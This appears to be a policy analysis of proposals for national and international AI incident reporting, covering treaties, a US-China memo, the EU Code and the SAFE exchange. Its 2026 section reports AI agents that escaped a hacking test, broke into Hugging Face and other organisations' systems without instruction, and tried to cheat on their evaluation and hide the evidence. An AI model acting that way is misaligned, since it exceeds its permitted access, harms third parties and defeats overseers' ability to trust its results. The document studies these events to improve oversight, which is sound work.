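The joint working group is the oddest part of the proposal. Developers understand these failures better than most officials do, and the memo presents the group as a way to ensure fairness and oversight. But its members would be reading about the weaknesses of their direct competitors in the country their government trusts least, so a company might well ask its government not to report. Experts from the national institutes could do the same review with less to gain commercially. The group also seems badly suited to preventing escalation, because a government deciding whether it is under attack would need an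 answer before the group could meet.

The memo's claim that neither country has a national system for AI incident reporting also needs correction. Wei and Heim counted China among the jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025, so at least one of the two governments may now have reports to share.

The duties in these texts differ mainly in their subject:

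| Text | Who reports | Subject | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Developers, perhaps data centres | Large training runs | National authorities, perhaps an international regime | None |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | States | Training runs above 10²² FLOP | Technical Body | Before the run |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IX | National agencies | Accidental discoveries | Research Controls division | None |
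| Scher and colleagues, Article X | Whistleblowers | Breaches and extinction risks | Coalition or a member state | None |
| Scholefield and colleagues, treaty | Cloud companies | Customers' use of compute | A designated authority | None |
| Scholefield and colleagues, groundwork | Companies, and citizens who wish to | Harm caused by AI | Not specified | None |
| US-China memo | Governments, voluntarily | Serious harm from AI in use | The other government | 48 hours |

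### Why the treaties are exact about computing power

Writing a proposal as a treaty does make it more precise, but mostly about compute. Scher and colleagues define twenty terms, including "training run", "AI hardware" and "covered chip cluster", but not "incident" or "accident". The treaty covers chip clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to register their clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

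The reviewers explain the appeal of compute by quoting researchers who call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Few companies make the chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and anyone with the figures can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. Incidents have none of these advantages, because nobody knows beforehand what one will look like, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the AI caused it.

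These are good reasons to find compute easier to regulate, but they do not fully explain why the drafters left incidents out. Compute thresholds are less certain than they look. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds for regulation at 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, 10²³ in Bilge's, 10²⁴ in Trager and colleagues' plan and 10²⁵ in PauseAI's. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues tell readers to treat their numbers as guesses. If drafters can guess a compute threshold and let experts revise it, they could do the same for the severity of an incident, as the memo did with $200,000.

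The main reason is probably that the drafters, like the designers of compliance agencies such as Belfield's, wanted to prevent a catastrophe by intervening at the training stage. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Hausenloy and colleagues criticise proposals to evaluate models only after they have been developed. On this view, a treaty has already failed by the time anyone reports harm.

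As with OpenAI's proposed authority, smaller failures still deserve attention because they may come first. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that some capabilities become evident only after millions of people have used a model. Incident reports are one way to learn about these capabilities, and they could also show that a threshold is too high.

Compute thresholds need checking because they become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴) after four years, which is close to the level below which the draft treaty requires no report. The treaty would restrict research to slow this trend, and its Technical Body would test models from declared runs to see whether the limits need to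 change.

But that sample would exclude models from runs below 10²² FLOP. If one of them caused serious damage, the Technical Body would have no assured way of learning about it, even though such an incident would be the evidence needed to lower the threshold. A duty to report serious incidents, whatever the size of the model, would provide that evidence without putting every small developer under inspection.

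### The case for mandatory reports and the case for voluntary ones

Scholefield and colleagues propose requiring companies to report harm, to build support for stronger measures. Other parts of their review also weigh against voluntary reporting, though they are not about incidents. They say many researchers think existing international efforts rely too much on voluntary commitments and broad principles, while AI faces less oversight than other high-risk industries. They also note that developers may have a conflict of interest when they test their own products for danger. The same conflict exists after an accident, when the developer holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose from publishing it.

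Scher and colleagues argue against relying on goodwill between states, though their argument is about chip monitoring. They concede that voluntary monitoring would be politically easier, but argue that some chip owners would refuse and that those who agreed would not trust each other. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

The US-China memo makes the opposite recommendation on the basis of the same mistrust. Because the two countries distrust each other, its author expects a reporting system to be most feasible if it is voluntary and lets governments and companies report for the sake of safety "without fear of retribution or penalties".

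Both arguments can be right, because a government can check another country's chips much more easily than its incidents. Satellites can find large data centres and sales records show who bought the chips, so a state that hides a big cluster runs a real risk of discovery. A duty to report that a model briefly got out of its test environment before an engineer shut it down would depend almost entirely on honesty or whistleblowers, because the event would not be visible by satellite. For near misses inside a developer, the memo's approach therefore seems more realistic between rival states.

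A reporting duty seems enforceable enough to matter, and worth negotiating, when an incident harms people in another country. The victims' government will often know that something happened, so it has some chance of catching a state that doesn't report it. That government also has the greatest need for an explanation.

Voluntary reporting also undermines the memo's aim of preventing escalation. Suppose a power grid in one country fails after an AI agent gets into its control system, and the other government sends no report. If reporting is voluntary, the first government learns almost nothing from this silence, because the agent may not have been the other government's, or that government may not know yet, may prefer not to say, or may have launched an attack. If reporting were a duty, silence would be a breach unless the other government had nothing to report, so silence from a state that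 usually kept its promises would be a somewhat more credible sign that it had nothing to report. The duty would have this effect even without fines, which the 1986 Convention also lacks.

The memo combines confidentiality, a promise not to punish, and voluntary reporting, which it would help to separate. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and reputations, and a promise not to punish removes the fear that a report will be used as evidence. A system could have both and still require governments to report. Making reporting voluntary mainly helps get governments to sign.

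The choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting also applies to developers, because a government can report only the incidents it knows about. The memo makes reporting voluntary for governments but does not explain how they would learn of incidents from developers. If developers' reports were also voluntary, a report would reach the other country only if both the company and its government chose to send it. National laws requiring companies to report would remove the company's choice without any agreement between Washington and Beijing. Scholefield and colleagues' demand for mandatory company reports is thus compatible with the memo's voluntary exchange between states.

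Some of the disagreement is only about timing. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their treaty soon, and they outline six stages that lead up to it and continue beyond it. In the second stage, the United States and China would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs and deployments. Other countries would begin with voluntary disclosures. This stage is meant to keep governments from mistaking rapid AI developments for signs of imminent aggression.

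An exchange of incident reports would serve that purpose at least as well as an annual list of AI systems, but Scher and colleagues do not include such an exchange. They could add the memo's system almost unchanged. After a few years of voluntary reports, negotiators would have real cases to help them define a serious incident, and they would know which kinds of incident each government had been willing to admit.

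## The 2026 calls for an international incident registry

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test of their hacking abilities at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to attack it. The incident gave governments a real case to debate, and by October hundreds of scientists were asking for an international body to record similar incidents.

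### The July case

The main dates are:

- 11–13 July: the agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the technical report by OpenAI (2026).
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.
- 5 August: OpenAI described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis.

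Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company did not yet know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts how it found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

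METR counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face and about 1,200 that exchanged messages. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days, longer than OpenAI's dates suggest.

OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the technical report's finding that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings.

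Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models breached three companies, two of which learned of the breach from Anthropic.

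### A UN role inside the laboratories

The first demands were for a national response. On 30 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) asked the Trump administration to investigate the breach with the help of independent auditors.

That month, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, made the broader argument that the UN has worked only on the "demand side" of AI, where people feel its effects, and has almost no presence on the "supply side", where companies build, evaluate and release frontier models. He says three things are missing: international technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, an arrangement for evaluating training runs, and shared infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders.

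First, Accascina would set up a small evaluation unit from existing UN resources, such as its International Computing Center. Laboratories already let the British and American AI institutes test their models under voluntary agreements, and the UN would invite the laboratories to extend these agreements to its unit. He expects them to be interested because they would gain a credential that other governments trust and could avoid a separate deal with each country.

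He admits that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories, but replies that nuclear inspections looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. The precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because the agency's model agreement on inspections dates only from the early 1970s.

Voluntary access is also fragile. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access to their models and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Washington can also stop laboratories from cooperating with the UN, since it has already done so with a close ally.

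Accascina notes the lack of incident reporting, but his proposed unit would only evaluate models, not do incident reporting. The proposal is therefore *silent* in the sense used here.

### The UN panel's brief

The UN had a body that could study incidents, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel a "significant overreach" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

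The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, using the July case as its evidence. Common Dreams reports that the panel distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, a system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent usually helps. In the second, which researchers call misalignment, a capable system works consistently towards a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, and greater competence can make the behaviour worse.

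The panel put the July case in the second group. The agents had tried to cheat on their evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal that nobody had assigned them. The panel also found that the safeguards for network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed at once.

An incident body would produce this kind of analysis, and the panel did it less than four weeks after the technical reports came out, much faster than it produces its annual reports. But its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it could study this case only because OpenAI, METR and Redwood had published so much about it. It could not study an incident that a developer kept to itself. The panel seems aware of this problem. According to elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA*, it has warned about the "information asymmetry" between companies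 and society.

Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, cited incident reporting as one of the practices by which aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage risk. She added that these practices may not be enough for more autonomous agents.

### What governments proposed in September

On the day of the brief, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The 22 signatories included the leaders of Canada, Australia, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, they asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He would start with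 comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. This makes sense because countries that distrust each other can agree to these more easily than to inspections.

The United States and China did not sign the leaders' call. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". China wanted restrictions and close cooperation.

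The United States and China nevertheless reached what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington announced an incident channel on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, along with a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could help prevent escalation, which was the main aim of the anonymous US-China memo.

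Whatever its terms, a deal for a channel between Washington and Beijing does not help other countries. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia would have had no claim to a report through that channel.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published an open letter asking for a new international body. Early coverage, such as UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, reported 350 signatories from 31 countries. Reuters reported about 400 from 34, and by 19 October the letter had 499. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*) that the drafters had consulted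 people in both AI and computer security.

dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three recommendations in full. One is about what companies should do now. Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software, should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems". At first they should air-gap these models by default, which means disconnecting them from the internet and other outside networks.

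Air-gapping is a simple standard for testing, and an auditor could check it. It is much harder to apply to commercial models because customers reach them over the internet. AFP, in NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, describes the recommendation as a rule for testing, but the recommendation's wording also covers deployment. Most frontier models can probably find some software flaws, so applying the recommendation literally would take many products offline. The signatories are unlikely to want that, and a definition of "cyber-capable" would help clarify which models the recommendation covers.

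Another recommendation is to create the international body, in consultation with governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity. It would standardise best practices for alignment and containment that give models more access to the outside world than air-gapping does. In effect, companies would keep their models disconnected until the body works out how to connect them safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* says that strengthening computer security enough for robust containment will "likely take years", and companies that want to sell agents that can use the internet may not wait that long.

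The body would also have a mandate to "record and track containment failures". The last recommendation is that security incidents involving such a failure "must be reported to the body and eventually made public", for learning and accountability.

### What the recommendations leave open

| Question | Answer in the recommendations | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Security incidents involving containment failure | Whether escapes that do no harm count |
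| Who reports? | None | Developer, tester, victim or government |
| To whom? | The international body | Any role for national authorities |
| How soon? | None | Any deadline |
| With what content? | None | Everything |
| Under what compulsion? | Reporting is a "must" | Who would enforce it |
| What happens next? | The body records and tracks failures, and incidents eventually become public | When, and who investigates |

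The registry is therefore *named*, not *specified*.

The scope is narrower than in the earlier proposals for AI incident databases, which is mostly an advantage. Mulgan and colleagues' observatory would have had to decide which of the many harms involving AI to include. A containment failure is a more definite event, because a developer that sets limits on a model can check whether the model exceeded them. Failures during testing would also clearly count, whereas the Carnegie Council's registry would have excluded them.

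A drawback of the narrow scope is that the registry would omit one of the more likely kinds of serious accident. In the earlier example of the deleted backups, the model stayed within its permitted access and nothing escaped, so the registry would not record the incident.

It is less clear whether developers would have to report near misses. The body would track "containment failures", but the duty to report covers "security incidents involving containment failure". Suppose a model gets out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone else's systems. This is a containment failure, but a developer could argue that it was not a security incident and not report it. Reuters made the scope look narrower still by describing a registry of "significant security incidents". The recommendations contain no such threshold, and BetaKit understood them to cover every security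 incident involving containment failure. The scope matters because small escapes are more common than large ones and can expose the same weakness earlier.

The recommendations also do not specify whether only the developer must report. AFP interpreted the duty as falling on companies, which is a natural reading. But Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it, and Australia's government knew independently about the intrusion there. Reports from victims would also be a check on developers that prefer not to disclose incidents.

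"Eventually" sets no deadline for publication. A delay is sensible while others could still exploit the same weakness. Security researchers often give a software maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a registry could adopt a similar rule. Without a fixed period, a company could keep asking for extensions. OpenAI published its technical report about six weeks after the attack ended, so a limit of a few months seems reasonable, at least for a summary.

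The same incident report may need to be handled differently for learning than for accountability, as Wei and Heim found in other industries. The body could publish the developer's name and the harm done but keep staff interviews confidential. The recommendations do not cover this.

### Whether these were only engineering failures

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of existential risk.

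The signatories partly agree with him. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and think stronger test environments could have prevented them. Toby Walsh, a signatory and AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Australia's ABC that disconnecting the test environment could have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

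OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, which seems more accurate than blaming either alone. Better isolation might have contained the agents, but weak isolation does not explain why they tried to get out. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, similarly said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

LeCun's view is compatible with a registry. Aviation authorities collect reports of engineering failures because other operators may have the same fault. If he is right, the registry would help companies fix their test environments, which is useful regardless of whether one believes in existential risk. People who think the cause was poor isolation will ask about networks and credentials, and those who suspect misalignment will also want to know how the developer trained the model, so a good report form would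 cover both.

### Existing law and voluntary commitments

On the Friday before the letter came out, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. This is the obvious position for a government that already has an AI law.

The Act may well let the EU take action against a developer that sells in Europe, but it is weaker as a substitute for a registry. It covers only the most serious incidents, and its duties centre on models that companies place on the European market, so it is unclear how far they apply to an unreleased model being tested in another country. One of the models in the July case was unreleased. Even a complete set of European reports would not automatically reach Australia or Canada.

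Another alternative to the registry is to rely on companies. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures, which has no formal enforcement mechanism. The letter's signatories do not think such commitments are enough. Their best evidence is that several companies tested dangerous models in badly isolated environments despite having strong reasons to protect their reputations. According to elDiarioAR, OpenAI employees had warned managers about the agents' behaviour, but the company chose not to stop its experiments because that would have delayed its commercial plans.

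The companies disclosed many of these incidents themselves, and the signatories of the July letter to the Trump administration praised OpenAI for reporting diligently. Defenders of voluntary measures could cite these disclosures, but nobody can tell from them how many other incidents there were. OpenAI also chose which week its outside investigators would examine. A mandatory registry would not remove these problems, but it would prohibit companies from concealing incidents.

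Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that the letter gives the proposed body no legal power over laboratories. States would have to impose the duty to report, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules. Walsh suggests that countries can share incident reports without adopting one system of regulation. Each could enforce reporting under its own law and send the reports to the common body.

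Canada may be moving in this direction. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board", which is still only under discussion. According to BetaKit, it would regulate testing, evaluation and release, and include incident reporting. The name recalls Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board. Because Solomon's board would also control releases, companies might be as reluctant to confide in it as in an inspecting agency.

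### The UN's preparations for 2027

On 25 November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. According to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), the draft supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

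According to CNews, Western governments objected most to the draft's passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. The EU had welcomed the scientific panel in February, so its opposition to this draft does not mean that it rejects all UN work on AI. The vote suggests that if a UN-run incident registry is proposed in the same text as access to technology, governments may vote it down for reasons unrelated to incidents.

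The Assembly will also hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports that the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted representatives from 170 countries and that its co-chairs expect the second to take place in New York. With so many participants, the Dialogue is a good place to win support for a registry, but drafting the registry's reporting form there would probably be difficult.

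The more technical preparatory work includes a group on identity and trust for AI agents, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched in July with the backing of 54 governments. Its work includes auditable records of what agents do. If agents carried a reliable identity, a victim could find out sooner whose agents had attacked it, though an agent that has escaped its controls might not keep its identification. Such standards would make incident reports more useful but cannot require anyone to send them.

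Singapore's convention would be one way to create that obligation. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action asking the General Assembly to start negotiations. A treaty would take years, but the 22 leaders who signed the September call could begin exchanging reports much sooner. Without the United States and China, they would not have direct authority over most frontier laboratories, but they would still have reports from victims in their own countries. Because the European Commission's president signed the call, they might also have some of the reports that American developers must file under the AI Act.

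## What developers would have to disclose, and why most designs leave it open

If the 22 leaders who signed the September call were to start exchanging reports, their officials would have to tell developers what to send. The international designs contain little guidance on this.

The table applies the same three grades to each of the seven questions. A cell is *specified* only if an official could apply the answer as it stands. Only rules about incidents count, so Scher and colleagues' exact rules on training runs do not affect their grades.

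| Design | Definition | Reporter | Recipient | Deadline | Required content | Compulsion | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues; Trager and colleagues; OpenAI's 2023 post; Belfield; Accascina; Hausenloy and colleagues; Scher and colleagues | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Chesterman, 2021 | named | specified | specified | named | silent | named | named |
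| Mulgan and colleagues | named | named | specified | silent | specified | silent | specified |
| Carnegie Council | named | silent | specified | named | named | silent | named |
| Gutierrez | named | silent | named | silent | silent | silent | specified |
| Bremmer and Suleyman | named | silent | named | silent | silent | silent | named |
| The Future Society | named | specified | named | named | named | specified | named |
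| Scholefield and colleagues, groundwork | named | specified | silent | silent | silent | specified | silent |
| US-China memo | specified | specified | specified | specified | specified | specified | specified |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | named | silent | specified | silent | silent | named | named |

Nine of the sixteen designs include some kind of incident function. Five of those nine specify who would receive the reports, which is easy to do in a proposal for a new body.

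Only the anonymous US-China memo defines an incident or sets a reporting deadline, and it proposes an exchange between the two governments that an international institution might later take over. None of the proposals for an international institution specifies which events developers would have to report or how soon.

As the designs stand, developers would have to disclose almost nothing specific to an international body. Two designs, the memo and Mulgan and colleagues' proposal, list what a report must contain. However, a government would write the summary the memo describes, and no developer would have to fill in the entries Mulgan and colleagues list.

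Some of the grades are close calls. Chesterman's proposal gets *specified* for the reporter because states would notify his agency of emergencies, although nobody would have to supply his clearinghouse with information. The October letter gets only *named* for compulsion because its "must" does not bind anyone in particular. A stricter or more lenient grader might change several cells, but the definition and deadline columns would still be nearly empty.

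### A form from the OECD

Several organisations and researchers have written much more exact schemes for other purposes. The OECD published a common reporting framework on 28 February 2025, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain how they chose the framework's 29 criteria. They collected 88 candidates from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a product recall portal, then kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

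Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name and version of the system and the organisation that developed it are all optional, so a report could be complete without identifying the model or including the date it failed. This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a bystander may not know these details, but it would be a poor minimum for developers, who usually know them. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more of the fields mandatory.

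The definition covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". This use of the word is broader than Wei and Heim's because it includes near misses. The same form is used to report actual harm and hazards, with a severity scale that runs from hazard to disaster.

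The framework sets a format for data and leaves the rest of a reporting system to others. It has no deadlines, and the OECD's policy catalogue entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists it as non-binding. An article on the OECD's AI site argues that security incidents need extra fields, such as one for classifying the vulnerability. It also calls for a clear route from a safety report to a security report, because people often cannot tell at first whether an incident reveals a weakness that others could exploit.

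### The European Union's deadlines

The EU has a legal duty to report incidents as well as a form. The European Commission's draft guidance on incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), cites Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

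The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, the time limit for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
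| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer gets twice as long to report a death as it does to report a cyberattack, perhaps because the drafters reasoned that an attack can spread while officials wait.

The time runs from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report must contain:

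1. the start and end dates, or the best approximation;
2. the harm and the victims;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model;
5. the material that shows the model's involvement;
6. the developer's response;
7. anything the developer recommends that the authorities do.

If the developer does not yet know something on the list, it records that in the report. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root-cause analysis, which covers the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. It also includes any connected patterns, such as data on near misses.

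This is the phased reporting that Wei and Heim suggested, with specific numbers added. Under the Code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should slightly ease companies' legal concerns about reporting.

The scheme still has gaps. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. Developers do not have to file a separate report for a near miss. Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but no one has to pass them to other countries.

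### An incident as a broken claim

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system for the United States in which a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument, with test results as evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Ortega defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, instead of listing harms.

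Suppose a developer claims its system cannot help a technically skilled person with no hacking background attack critical infrastructure. If the developer finds someone using the system to prepare an attack on an electricity substation, the claim looks false and the developer has to report it, whether or not the attack cuts power.

Ortega takes this approach from other dangerous industries, where operators must report a failed safeguard even if it causes no harm. In 2024 an American nuclear plant notified its regulator because a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories that do genetic engineering must report an organism's escape from containment even when nobody has come close to falling ill. An AI model's escape from a test environment is a fairly close parallel.

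The regime has three phases, the first of which is preparing the case. In the second, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through a phone line or email address monitored at all hours. The initial notice describes the events leading up to the incident, its effects, and the developer's response so far. The agency coordinates emergency measures if necessary.

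In the third phase, the agency can investigate with access to documents and the model. It can then order all relevant developers, including developers that had no incident, to change their safety procedures.

Ortega objects that the OECD's wording gives a developer's staff no clear test. In his example, an incident team learns of a plan to attack a water plant by flooding its computers with traffic. Without an expert on water systems, the team may not know whether the attack "could plausibly" cause serious harm. His own test is easier to apply because the developer has done much of the thinking beforehand, though he admits hard cases would remain.

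His definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since a claim they never made cannot weaken. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. That would probably work inside one country, but it is harder between countries, because two developers with different cases could suffer the same failure and only one would have to report it. An international version would need a minimum set of claims that every developer makes.

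### An exchange that industry proposed

The most recent scheme comes from companies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft was written by contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat, Hugging Face and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report. The list includes an AI system that gets into another organisation's systems without authorisation, a breach of confidential information, and an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. The timetable has four steps:

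- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it.
- They report on repairs within 90 days.

Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and the duty to report still applies if a company's system or staff mistook a real network for a simulated one. The Linux Foundation also wants SAFE to turn reports into tests, detection rules and model configurations that other organisations can use, which is more than most of the observatory proposals offer.

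SAFE's weakness is that only members would have duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the draft in August. Axios reports that the draft also has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details.

### Fields that an international design could adopt

Between them, these schemes contain nearly everything that an international reporting form would need. The first notice should ask only for what a developer can know within a few days:

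- who is reporting, their relation to the incident, and a contact who answers at any hour;
- when the incident began and ended, as far as anyone knows;
- when the reporter detected it, and when it first suspected its own model;
- the model and version, and whether it was on public release, in internal use or under test;
- what the system did, and which limit it exceeded;
- the countries and organisations affected, and whether the reporter has told them;
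- whether the harm is continuing, and what the reporter has done to stop it;
- what the recipient should do now, and what nobody has established yet.

A later report would add:

- the root cause, with the safeguards that failed;
- how autonomously the system was acting, and whether several AI systems interacted;
- the type of vulnerability, in terms that security teams already use;
- related near misses;
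- the repairs, and how other developers can check for the same fault.

Neither the OECD's list nor the EU's includes the date when the developer first suspected an incident, although the EU's deadlines depend on when the developer became aware of it. Without that date, a recipient cannot tell whether a report is late.

A developer should also keep some evidence that it does not report. SAFE's list covers prompts, records of what agents did, their use of tools, and their identities, permissions and credentials. The EU Code requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least five years. An international registry should not collect working passwords, and much of the rest would interest a competitor, so it makes sense for the developer to hold this material until an investigator has a reason to ask for it.

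### The July case under each design

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what these choices would mean in practice. This is what each type of design would have required:

| Design | Report due? | From whom | When | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance agencies | No | Nobody | – | – |
| Chesterman's agency | If Washington saw an emergency that threatened other countries | US government | "Early" | Not listed |
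| Mulgan and colleagues' observatory | No, but anyone could send one | Perhaps Hugging Face or a whistleblower | Any time | The incident, its consequences, the system's purpose, training and tests |
| Carnegie Council's registry | No, because it covers only deployed systems | Nobody | – | – |
| The Future Society's duty | If it counts as severe | OpenAI | "Immediately" | Corrective actions |
| Gutierrez's secretariat; Bremmer and Suleyman's board | No | Nobody | – | – |
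| Treaties on computing power | No | Nobody | – | – |
| Scholefield and colleagues' groundwork | If it counts as harm | OpenAI | No date | Not listed |
| US-China memo | No, because it covers AI in use | Nobody | – | – |
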